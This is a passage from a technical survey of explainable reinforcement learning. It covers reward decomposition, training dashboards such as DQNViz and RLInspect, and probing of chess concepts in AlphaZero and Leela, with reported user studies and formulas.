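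How much this matters depends on how often an agent's learned expectations differ from its actual behaviour. Yau and colleagues gave an example of such a mismatch in their reply to the reviewers. The reviewer who had asked about simulation accepted that one could engineer such cases but wanted evidence from realistic ones. The meta-reviewer of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* also asked for experiments showing that the mismatch occurs in the real world. A user study of another way of reading an agent's predictions had already found a mismatch in a simple strategy game.

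### Splitting the expected reward by type

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) divides a Q-value by type of reward. In a simulated moon landing, for example, separate Q-values for fuel use, the crash penalty and the bonus for landing safely add up to the ordinary Q-value. This decomposition would distinguish the two routes in the chain only if rooms A and B gave different types of reward.

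The agent picks the next action with the highest total value and updates every component as if it will take that action. An older method called HRA updates each component as if the agent will take whichever next action is best for that component, so the components can describe incompatible futures. In a grid called Cliffworld, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its separate Q-values showed that it expected an extra reward of gold from every action that did not end the game. HRA had updated the gold component as if the agent would later go for the gold, and the treasure component as if it would take the treasure. Taking the treasure would end the game and rule out the gold, so it looked worse than waiting.

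To explain why the agent prefers one action to another, the interface subtracts the second action's component values from the first's. When there are many components, it can also pick out the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose that firing the main engine differs from doing nothing by +6 for speed, +4 for distance from the landing pad, +1 for leg contact, −7 for fuel and −1 for tilt. The disadvantages add up to 8, so speed and distance are enough to explain the choice. The interface then adds to the explanation the fewest disadvantages needed to show that both advantages are necessary. Fuel is enough, because its 7 points outweigh either speed or distance alone.

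In the moon landing, the display showed that extra rewards meant to guide training dominated the decisions of agents that landed well. The rewards for landing and crashing hardly mattered, even close to the ground. The display also showed large positive values for components that could only be penalties. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced these values to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. The optimiser had produced small positive values early in training, and later updates amplified them. An ordinary Q-value would probably have hidden this error, because it is the sum of the components.

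### A mismatch that users noticed

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested bar charts of these component values on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game and tried to predict each one before seeing it. Some saw the bar charts after each decision, some saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's values, and others saw both or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions.

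Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent expected penalties for harming friendly units when it had no reason to. The trained agent appeared never to attack a friendly unit if it had another option, yet its values for attacking enemies often included a large penalty for damaging friendly units. The agent had learned with SARSA, a method that estimates the value of the policy followed during training, including its random exploratory moves. Some of those moves had hit friendly units, and the values still included the resulting penalties after training, when the random moves had stopped.

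This is a real example of the mismatch the reviewers asked about, though it involves reward types and SARSA rather than belief maps and Q-learning. Watching the trained agent would not have explained the penalties, because the agent no longer made the moves that caused them.

The benefits for users in general were less clear. People who saw reward bars described the agent significantly better than those who did not, but only the group that saw both displays did significantly better than the group that saw neither. The displays did not reliably help people predict the agent's next move. In three of the 14 decisions, people who saw both displays predicted least accurately, apparently because they had too much information to weigh, and people who saw neither predicted most accurately.

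### Asking "why", "why not" and "when"

*Why? Why not? When?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2022) introduces PolicyExplainer, a tool designed to let people without experience of reinforcement learning question an agent by clicking on its actions. Two of its panels show predictions. One shows the Q-values of the available actions, and the other shows the path the agent takes from a chosen state to its goal.

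The interface answers the questions using a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on features of the state. The software trains the tree to copy the agent's policy, and the tree agrees with it at least 99% of the time. For "why", the interface lists the tests that lead to the chosen action. For "why not", it finds the most similar state in which the agent would take the alternative action, and shows the rules for both. For "when", it shows the three rules that cover the most states in which the agent takes the action.

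These rules describe the conditions under which the agent acts, but not what it expects to happen. In one demonstration, a robot that can carry two boxes collects them one at a time. A user asks why it moved east instead of picking up the second box. The answer shows that the robot picks up a box only when it is carrying nothing. This lets the user predict the robot's behaviour but does not explain why it prefers two trips. The Q-values show only that the robot expects slightly less reward from picking up the second box.

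Ten computer science students compared PolicyExplainer with an interface that gave its answers as text. They took an average of 40 seconds to understand a "why" answer in PolicyExplainer and 98 seconds in the text version. For "why not" the times were 59 and 87 seconds, and for "when" both were about 56 seconds. The averages for the text version leave out trials that participants abandoned, so they probably understate how hard it was to read. The students rated PolicyExplainer significantly higher for understanding and trust. However, they interpreted the explanations correctly in all completed trials with either interface, so the study shows an advantage in speed and effort rather than accuracy. Three HIV researchers also found PolicyExplainer easy to use on a simulated treatment problem, though one suggested replacing the Q-values with confidence values.

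### Adding time to the prediction

Belief maps do not show when the agent expects to reach a state. With a discount factor of 0.9, an entry of 0.81 could mean one certain visit two steps ahead or a 90% chance of a visit on the next step. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem for rewards by having the agent predict the reward at each step. In its example, a drone can fly up to a chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. The Q-values look similar, at 3.26 for going up and 3.52 for going down. The step-by-step predictions are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26 for going up, and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for going down.

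Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents to make such predictions. Training the network only on the total did not produce the right individual rewards, so they had to train each prediction separately. This is the same ambiguity as in the two-route chain. They also note that nobody had shown belief maps to work in complex environments.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) predict the probability of chosen events at each future step. They first trained a taxi agent that could run out of fuel, then trained separate estimators to explain it. With 10 units of fuel, the estimators predicted that the taxi would probably pick up its passenger after four or five steps and finish without refuelling. With 9 units, they predicted that it would refuel first and reach the passenger at step 18 or later. A single Q-value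 would not have revealed this change of plan. Because the estimators were trained after the agent, the result is further evidence that people can explain a policy's likely future after training, but it does not recover the expectations behind the agent's original Q-values.

The estimates were accurate on average, with mean squared errors below 0.001, but some were far off. For actions that the taxi would choose, the largest errors in an event's probability averaged between 0.12 and 0.28, depending on the event. For actions it would not choose, they reached 0.78. Ruggeri and colleagues consider the explanations reliable, but a user who asks why the taxi did not take an action depends on the predictions for those rejected actions.

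Other recent work has mostly made such explanations easier to request or more causal. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses language models to answer questions about a reinforcement learner, and can split the learner's Q-values by both reward type and time. *CausalXRL* (2026) learns a graph of causes and effects to explain agents that have finished training. Domain experts found it useful in an exploratory study, but experts must first specify understandable variables. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that counterfactual methods, which look for a similar state in which the agent would act differently, have been used only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

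Two recent studies also examined how people respond to contrastive explanations. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), participants supervised a system that steers ships away from collisions. They generally found it helpful to compare the proposed manoeuvre with an alternative, and one found the proposal easier to accept as a result. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied agents whose programs contain explicit beliefs and goals. Contrastive explanations were shorter than full ones, and participants reported more trust and better understanding. But more trust is useful only if the agent deserves it, and neither finding establishes that people became better at rejecting bad decisions. The BDI study also warns that poor or overlong explanations can reduce trust, and recommends ensuring that the comparison uses the alternative the user had in mind, for instance by letting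 the user name it.

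## DQNViz and later training dashboards

DQNViz is a training dashboard, a set of linked charts that show how an agent's behaviour changes while it learns. Wang, Gou and colleagues (2019) built it for DQN, the Atari-playing Q-learner described earlier, and used it to study an agent learning Breakout. A belief map explains one value at a time, but training involves millions of decisions, so a developer first has to find the ones worth explaining. Watching the agent play slows training and can take days, so developers often rely mostly on a curve of average reward.

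In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into rows of bricks. The agent can move left, move right, fire a new ball or do nothing. Bricks are worth 1, 4 or 7 points, with the most valuable at the top. The game ends when the agent has missed the ball five times.

### Four linked views

Two of the designers, Liang Gou and Hao Yang, also patented the system for Visa. The patent, *Method, system, and computer program product for implementing reinforcement learning* (2023), describes a training run of 200 epochs. Each epoch has 250,000 training steps and 25,000 test steps, and the network does not change during the test steps. At every test step, the software saves the action, whether it was random, the reward, the screen, the number of lives left, the Q-value and its target, and whether the game ended.

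The statistics view covers the whole of training, with line charts of average reward, number of games, average Q-value and prediction error, and stacked charts of the mix of actions and rewards. When the user points at an epoch, the epoch view breaks down that epoch's actions and rewards game by game.

The trajectory view plots each game as a line showing the paddle's distance from the right-hand wall at each step. Colours show the actions, and bars in the background mark rewards and random moves. Clicking on the line plays that part of the game as a video. For a short stretch of play, the segment view shows which parts of the screen activated each of the network's 160 filters, the units that detect features in an image.

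To find repeated behaviour, the software cuts the games into segments of, for example, 100 steps and groups those with similar paddle movements. Users can then write a pattern as a search expression and count how often it occurs in each epoch. If 0 stands for doing nothing, the expression 0{30,} finds every stretch of at least 30 idle steps. In the list of rewards, (70+){5,} finds at least five 7-point hits in a row with only unrewarded steps between them. Such a run usually means the ball is bouncing around above the bricks.

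### From an odd epoch to a movement pattern

In the patent's example, average reward rose over the 200 epochs, and 4-point and 7-point bricks made up a growing share of the rewards. Epoch 37 was an exception. The trajectory view showed that the agent kept standing still or hesitating (repeatedly switching between left and right). The mix of rewards improved again in epoch 38.

The agent still hesitated at times in epoch 120, when it was playing much better. A close-up of the trajectory showed that random actions had ended the hesitation. In the same epoch, the agent used a successful strategy of aiming the ball at one side of the wall until it had dug a tunnel, and the ball then bounced among the top rows. The Q-value rose while the agent dug and began to fall once the ball was through, because fewer valuable bricks remained.

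In the segment view, the filters picked out only part of the ball's path at epochs 1 and 10 but all of it at epoch 120, which suggested one reason for the agent's progress. This comparison is a simple way to track concepts across checkpoints. The highlighted pixels show what activated a filter, but not whether that filter affected the agent's choice of action.

### Random actions at the right moment

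Random actions can also do harm. If the agent is moving left to catch the ball, a random step to the right may make it lose a life. The patent therefore describes a test of whether a trained agent still needs random actions. Without them, the agent played well for about 1,080 steps, scored 374 points and lost a life. It then needed to fire a new ball, but did nothing for about 15,000 steps, after which the game appears to have crashed.

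The next test used random actions only when the agent seemed stuck, meaning it had earned nothing for 20 steps and kept repeating one action or a short sequence. This broke up short repetitions. But in one run the agent got into a loop of about 50 steps, sending the ball back and forth along the same path, and the software missed it because it only checked for sequences of up to seven steps.

Wang and colleagues compared this rule with fixed rates of random actions over 25,000 steps of play and averaged the results over ten runs. The last column of the table shows the total reward divided by the number of games.

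| When the agent acts at random | Random actions | Games | Total reward | Reward per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of steps | 1,269.4 | 16.6 | 4,198.6 | 253 |
| 2% of steps | 492.1 | 9.9 | 3,780.8 | 382 |
| When stuck | 503 | 11.4 | 4,899.2 | 430 |

The agent earned 17% more with the new rule than with the 5% rate, and took 60% fewer random actions. It also earned 30% more than with the 2% rate, which produced about as many random actions as the new rule, so the timing of those actions made a difference. These figures are for short runs of play and do not show that the rule makes an agent learn faster.

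The 5% rate beats the 2% rate on total reward but does much worse per game. This may be because an agent that loses sooner starts more new games, each with a full wall of bricks.

### Four common learning records

AIXIjs can plot information gain because its agent has explicit beliefs. Most neural-network agents do not, so developers rely on less direct records of learning. The simplest is the average return over N games, where R is the sum of the rewards in one game:

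average return = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

The second record is the prediction error from the Q-learning update, the target minus the current Q-value. Dashboards usually plot the average of its square, called the loss. The third record, policy entropy, measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the n available actions. If π(a) is the probability of action a in a given state, then

entropy = −Σ π(a) ln π(a) / ln n

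This is 1 when all actions are equally likely and 0 when the agent always takes the same one. The fourth record is the size of each policy update. Kalra, Singh and Jose (2024), in *RLInspect*, measure it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the action probabilities before an update, p, with those after it, q:

update size = ½ Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / m(a)] + ½ Σ q(a) ln [q(a) / m(a)]

Here m(a) is the average of p(a) and q(a). The result lies between 0 and about 0.69. If an agent's two actions start out equally likely, changing their probabilities to 51% and 49% gives about 0.00005, while changing them to 90% and 10% gives 0.10.

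| Record | Healthy curve | Unhealthy curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | Rises, then levels off at a good score | Stays low, or collapses after rising |
| Prediction error | Settles at a low level, with some bumps as the agent reaches new situations | Keeps growing, or jumps as the return falls |
| Policy entropy | Starts high and falls gradually | Drops to almost zero early on, or climbs again late in training |
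| Update size | Small, and shrinking as training settles | Stays large, or jumps suddenly |

Kalra and colleagues warn that the reward can rise while the agent gets worse. A rising reward can also hide a fault, as it did with the Breakout agent. The agent's average reward in tests rose over 200 epochs, but 5% of its actions were random, which kept it from staying stuck for long. Its tendency to freeze became obvious only without these random actions.

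The other three records can look healthy even when an agent is doing nothing. If the screen never changes and no reward arrives, the agent can predict the result almost perfectly, choose the same action every time and have almost nothing to correct. A rising loss may also be harmless. Doubling every reward doubles the errors and quadruples their squares, so the loss can grow just because the agent has started to reach more valuable bricks.

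### RLInspect: checking several parts of training together

RLInspect produces a report with separate charts for states, actions, rewards and the network's internal updates. The state charts project each state onto a two-dimensional plot, so users can see which regions the agent has explored and which it has trained on. The network charts show the weights and the gradients, which determine how training changes each weight.

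For actions, RLInspect converts Q-values into probabilities and reports confidence, defined as 1 minus their entropy. Confidence does not always approach 1 as a well-behaved agent finishes training, although Kalra and colleagues argue that it should. At the junction where left is worth 4.2 and right 3.9, RLInspect's formula gives left a probability of 57% and the agent a confidence of only 0.02. If those values are correct, further training will not change them. Multiplying every reward by ten would raise the confidence to 0.72, although the agent would still go left. The trend in confidence is therefore more informative than its level.

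Kalra and colleagues tried the tool on cartpole, the pole-balancing task. From about episode 650, confidence fell, the policy changed more with each update, and rewards became more variable. Between episodes 666 and 672 the gradients almost vanished, which Kalra and colleagues blame for the drop in performance. But the trouble had begun about 16 episodes earlier, and near-zero gradients should make updates smaller, not larger. The charts helped to show when the fault occurred but did not establish its cause.

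### DRLViz: linking memory to actions

The Breakout agent makes each decision from the last four screens. An agent moving through rooms also has to remember things it can no longer see. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) studies such an agent in a simulator based on the game Doom. The agent must collect four items in a fixed order within 525 steps, and it sees only what is in front of it. Its memory is 128 numbers between −1 and 1. At each step, the network updates these numbers using their previous values and the current image, then uses them to choose an action.

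DRLViz displays this memory as a heat map with one column per step and one row per number. Users can filter it by the agent's movements or by events, such as an item coming into view. If the agent takes a wrong turn, a developer can check which rows were active then and how active they were elsewhere in the game.

The heat map shows numbers that the agent uses, but a row that becomes active whenever a particular item is in view may not have made the agent turn. Jaunet and colleagues argue that modern training methods make high activity in unused parts of the memory very unlikely, which is a good reason to look at the active rows first. To test whether a row affected a particular decision, a developer would have to change its value and see whether the action changed.

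### Choosing which moments to show

DQNViz and DRLViz are for specialists who have time to search for revealing moments in an agent's behavior. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020), from the research institute SRI International, presents a framework that picks out such moments automatically and turns them into short videos. It finds them using the agent's value estimates and counts of the states it visited, the actions it took and what followed.

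The framework identifies three pairs of opposites. Frequent and infrequent moments are the states that the agent visited most and least. A moment is certain if the agent nearly always took the same action in it, and uncertain if the agent's choices varied widely. The framework measures this by applying the entropy formula above to the actions the agent actually took, so the result does not depend directly on the scale of the rewards. Maxima are states that the agent values at least as highly as any state that has followed them, and minima are states that it values no more highly than any state that has followed them. The framework can also show the most likely sequence from a minimum to a maximum.

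Sequeira and Gervasio tested the videos with three agents that played Frogger, a game in which frogs cross a road and then jump across a river on logs. The first agent was well tuned and reached level 4.6 on average. The second could see cars from too far away, which made it overcautious, and it reached level 2.0. The third lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, whereas the others lost 200. It never entered the river, so it never got past level 1. Such an agent can raise its return by avoiding the river, even though it has to cross the river to win.

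The study recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77, leaving out those who did badly on a quiz about the game or rushed through the survey. Each participant saw six of the 11 types of video, which showed the three agents side by side. Most videos contained four clips of about five seconds each. The participants, who were not told that the players were computer programs, judged where each player spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels, and whether it needed help.

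The table shows how much the participants' comparisons of the three agents differed from the agents' actual results. A score of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible difference.

| Moments in the video | Can reach advanced levels | Needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
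| Maxima and minima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| One of each of the six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Sequence from minimum to maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |

People who saw only frequent moments compared the agents' levels correctly but misjudged which ones needed help, while people who saw only infrequent moments did the reverse. People who saw a video with both kinds judged both fairly accurately, because frequent moments show how an agent usually plays and infrequent ones often show how it fails. Videos of minima alone made all three agents look similarly weak.

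Mixing different kinds of clips did not always help, though. Clips of moments when the agent was certain gave people a more accurate picture on their own than when combined with clips of uncertain moments. The mixture of all six kinds did badly and left participants least confident. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the variety confused people and that too many of the clips showed agents in rare or uncertain situations. The single sequence did well on both questions and left participants most confident.

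None of the videos conveyed the third agent's problem. Participants thought it needed practice everywhere, when its real difficulty was getting onto the logs. This result is hard to interpret because the study measured the need for practice by the number of deaths in each area. The agent never entered the river, so it never died there, and a participant's correct choice of the river would have counted as wrong.

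### Training language-model agents

These early tools depend heavily on the kind of agent they display. *ReLVis* (Saldanha et al., 2019) criticises DQNViz for working with only one game and a small set of actions. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models, whose output is text.

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, offer 362 game tasks for this purpose. Each task presents the game as a grid of text characters with a legend, and the model writes out its reasoning before it names an action. In their main training method there are no Q-values to plot. The model plays a group of games of the same task, and the software calculates an advantage for each game:

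advantage = return of this game − average return of the group

If four games have returns of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. Training then makes the text the model wrote in the first game more likely and the text it wrote in the others less likely. If all four games have the same return, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. A flat return curve may therefore mean that the games are too hard or too easy. A plot of the spread of returns within each group would reveal this.

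The reasoning text and the actions in a game get the same advantage, so a lucky win reinforces even bad reasoning. The software limits how much the policy changes. It ignores the advantage for any piece of text whose probability has shifted by more than 0.1 since the model wrote it, and adds a small penalty for changes in probability.

Training can collapse when updates are too large. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the game Snake with a budget of 6,144 games. On the easy version, with groups of 32 games, the final return was 0.587 at a learning rate of one millionth and 0.900 at five millionths. At ten millionths, the return collapsed towards zero.

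A return curve shows such a collapse but not what the model was doing. GlyphBench's replay tool shows each step's observation, reasoning text, action, reward and any saved memory together. Researchers can use it to check whether an agent is taking more direct routes, recovering from mistakes or getting stuck repeating moves. The trajectory view in DQNViz also revealed repeated moves that left an agent stuck, but GlyphBench's tool adds the reasoning the model wrote at the time. The example Creus Castanyer and colleagues print is the last move of a successful game, so it illustrates the display but not its value for debugging.

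Creus Castanyer and colleagues also compared Qwen3.5-4B with a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, before any training on these games. The larger model scored higher and finished in an average of 23.9 turns, compared with 72.8 for the smaller one. They suggest that the smaller model spent longer on unproductive actions and reasoning. Researchers could check this in the replays.

Other recent work aims to keep this kind of training stable. Creus Castanyer and colleagues cite RAGEN (2025), which studies instability in training over many turns, and AgentGym-RL (2026), which gradually lengthens the interactions.

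Training is harder to monitor when it covers many tasks. When Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained one model on 100 tasks, its average return on new games rose from 0.012 to 0.319 in 100 updates. An average can rise even if the model gets worse on some tasks, so they also plot each task separately. The training used about 102,000 games, 1,024 per update. Developers can replay only a tiny fraction of these, and some now use language models to search the rest.

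## AlphaZero: tracking chess concepts during training

A return curve shows that an agent is improving, but not what it has learned. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts, such as king safety, in its activations at many points in training.

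AlphaZero combines a neural network with a Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of planner AIXIjs uses. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1 that forecasts the result of the game. The search then explores possible continuations before the program moves. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's move probabilities and the final result. McGrath and colleagues examined only the network, whose highest-probability move is not always the one AlphaZero would play after searching.

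### Fitting a probe

A probe is a simple predictor that estimates a concept from a network's activations. The researchers first write the concept as a function that gives a number for any position. For example, one function gives 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with hand-written formulas for things like mobility and threats. McGrath and colleagues added 116 of their own. For each concept, they then:

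1. computed its value for up to 100,000 positions from human games
2. ran these positions through one checkpoint and recorded the activations at one layer
3. fitted a probe to predict the concept from those activations
4. scored the probe on positions it had not seen
5. repeated the process for every layer and checkpoint.

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. Fitting finds the weights that minimise

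average of (g(z) − c)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

Here c is the true value of the concept, z is the set of activations, g(z) is the probe's estimate, and the wᵢ are its weights. The λ term penalises large weights, which makes the probe rely on fewer activations. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe also converts its total into a number between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe doesn't change AlphaZero's network.

The score for a numerical concept is

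r² = 1 − Σ (c − g(z))² / Σ (c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that 50% counts as 0. A probe that is right 80% of the time therefore scores 0.6.

### Reading a what–when–where plot

McGrath and colleagues show each concept's score at every layer and training step in a what–when–where plot. The plot includes two controls, layer 0 (the board itself) and step 0 (a network with random weights). A high score at either means the concept was easy to read before AlphaZero learned anything. As a third control, they fitted probes to random labels, and these probes scored zero everywhere.

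A rising score means that a weighted sum can now predict the concept more accurately. The network has not gained information about the position, because the board already determines every concept. Whether a king is in check, for instance, depends on how several pieces and empty squares line up, which is hard to compute by giving each square a separate weight.

In many of the plots, scores stay low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rise quickly through the early layers and level off by about layer 10. The score for whether the opponent threatens immediate checkmate keeps rising through the later layers, which suggests that those layers are still computing the consequences of the next move. The score for Stockfish's measure of threats rises and later falls as AlphaZero gets stronger. AlphaZero may have come to assess threats differently from Stockfish, so the fall doesn't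 necessarily mean that it lost the concept.

McGrath and colleagues examined the probes' largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score. In all 12 of these cases where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero's network accounts for such possible captures, whereas Stockfish relies on its search to find them.

### What AlphaZero learned and when

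To see how the concepts related to AlphaZero's judgement of a position, McGrath and colleagues also fitted a predictor in the other direction, from the concepts to the network's value:

predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. The weights show which concepts best account for the value at each checkpoint. The table combines these results with those from the probes and the opening moves.

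| Training steps | Change |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space begin to help predict the network's value |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to help, but only slightly |
| 25,000–60,000 | The network quickly adopts standard opening moves |
| From about 32,000 | Probe scores for many concepts rise sharply, and king safety, threats and mobility gain weight |
| 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces are close to those in chess manuals |

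Stockfish's imbalance score, which rates combinations of pieces, shows why both analyses are useful. Probes could predict it from early layers but not from the last one, and it had almost no weight in predicting the value. Early-layer probe scores alone would have made it look more important than it was.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games between checkpoints before he saw the other results. The 32,000-step version won all 100 games against the 16,000-step version, which he thought evaluated material only crudely. The 64,000-step version then beat the 32,000-step version 79 times and lost once. He thought the main difference was that it handled king safety better. The order he described, with material before king safety, matches the table, but it is one expert's judgement.

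### Opening moves and human history

AlphaZero began training with all 20 legal first moves about equally likely, which gives an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million steps, the entropy had fallen to an average of 2.86 bits. In human play, it rose over time. Almost everyone in recorded games from 1400 to 1800 began by moving the king's pawn two squares, so the entropy was only 0.33 bits, but it reached 1.87 bits in top-level play at the end of the twentieth century.

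However, the human records pool the choices of many fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's history covers one player, including its time as a beginner. The contrast may therefore be weak evidence of how an individual person learns chess.

AlphaZero's opening preferences changed suddenly during training. At first, all 20 legal replies to the king's pawn opening were equally likely, so four standard replies had a combined probability of 20%. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, this rose to 80%. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network had by then learned the concepts it needed to recognise good openings. The timing fits this explanation but cannot establish the cause, because so much else was improving in the same period.

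Training runs also differed. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main third moves, which experts now consider about equally good. Two of four runs gave one move a probability of 86–89%, and the other two runs gave the other move 89–93%. A record of one run's learning may therefore be a poor guide to another's.

### Does the network use what a probe finds?

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that concept methods like theirs show correlation, not causation. A probe can extract information that the network never uses. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one way to test whether a model uses a concept. Researchers locate the concept in the activations with a probe, remove that part, and measure how much the model's performance changes.

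In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues compared probes with behaviour in an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. As a control, they scrambled the cells of every board in the same way, which kept the information but destroyed the patterns, and subtracted the probes' accuracy on these boards from their accuracy on the original ones. They also set up positions that the agent could win only by using a particular concept. Across 21 checkpoints, the agent began to improve at these positions before the probes improved, apparently because its search found the concepts before the network encoded them. Probing the network alone can therefore make an agent seem to gain an ability later than it did. The researchers note that they did not show that the encoded concepts caused the winning moves.

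In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested for causation by changing the activations of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They used puzzles that Leela's network solved without search but a weaker version did not. A probe could predict the player's move after the opponent's reply, two turns ahead, with 92% accuracy.

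To check whether this information mattered, they ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy with a different best move. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original one. When they did this at layer 10 for the square where the following move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. They also tested all the other squares except the altered one and the one where the first move would land. The most influential of these reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

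But information can influence a network's output without determining it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's move-choosing stage to its middle layers. They found thousands of puzzles in which a middle layer yielded the correct move but the final output did not. Probes could still identify the player's following move in up to 79% of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones, and interfering with this information still made the correct first move less likely.

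Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers were favouring safe moves over sacrifices. They shifted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, as defined by Stockfish 8. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

### Teaching unfamiliar concepts to grandmasters

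Probes can find only the concepts that someone has thought to define. A post on the Alignment Forum, *linkpost acquisition of chess knowledge in alphazero*, welcomed the chess results but doubted that the approach would extend easily to fuzzier domains, where people cannot write reliable formulas for the concepts. McGrath and colleagues also searched for recurring patterns in the activations without using labels, but could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

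Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used the search to find new concepts. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a list of weights, v, that gave the preferred line at least as high a score at every step:

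minimise Σ |vᵢ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the preferred and rejected lines. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.

Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that they could teach to an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. This student network learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. To test for novelty, they then kept only the concepts that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of those remaining.

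Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
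| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The grandmasters' performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned only to look for counterintuitive moves. A control group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped rule out the second possibility, but the study used that control only for the student networks.

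It is also hard to say what the grandmasters learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square, which made a later queen sacrifice work. Schut and colleagues concede that this puzzle has nothing obvious in common with another for the same concept.

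### Following features in language models

Researchers now track language models across checkpoints in similar ways. *LensLapse* (2026) is a browser tool with a slider for moving through 38 checkpoints of Pythia, a family of models with public training histories. A grid shows the word that each layer would predict at each position in a text, and clicking a cell plots its probabilities over training. The tool needs no hand-written concepts, but it shows only predicted words.

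Probes of language models need the same controls as probes of AlphaZero. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) tested how well probes could read two kinds of information about geometric constraints from eight models. For one kind, the probes scored 0.72–0.74 on trained models and 0.68–0.69 on models with random weights, so most of the score did not come from training. Model size also affects probe results. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed Pythia models for an association set up in the prompt. Probe accuracy rose steadily during training in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, but it showed no significant rise in models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, where it ended no better than chance.

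A further difficulty is that a feature found at one checkpoint has no automatic counterpart at another, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, addressed this with a crosscoder, a network that learns one shared set of features from the activations of several checkpoints. They then estimated how much each feature helped a model choose verbs that agree with their subjects. The effect of a feature is the change in

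log p(wrong word) − log p(correct word)

when the feature is set to zero. Computing this exactly for every feature would be slow, so they approximated it. Their measure, RelIE, is the share of a feature's total effect that falls at each checkpoint:

RelIE at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / sum of |effects| at all the checkpoints

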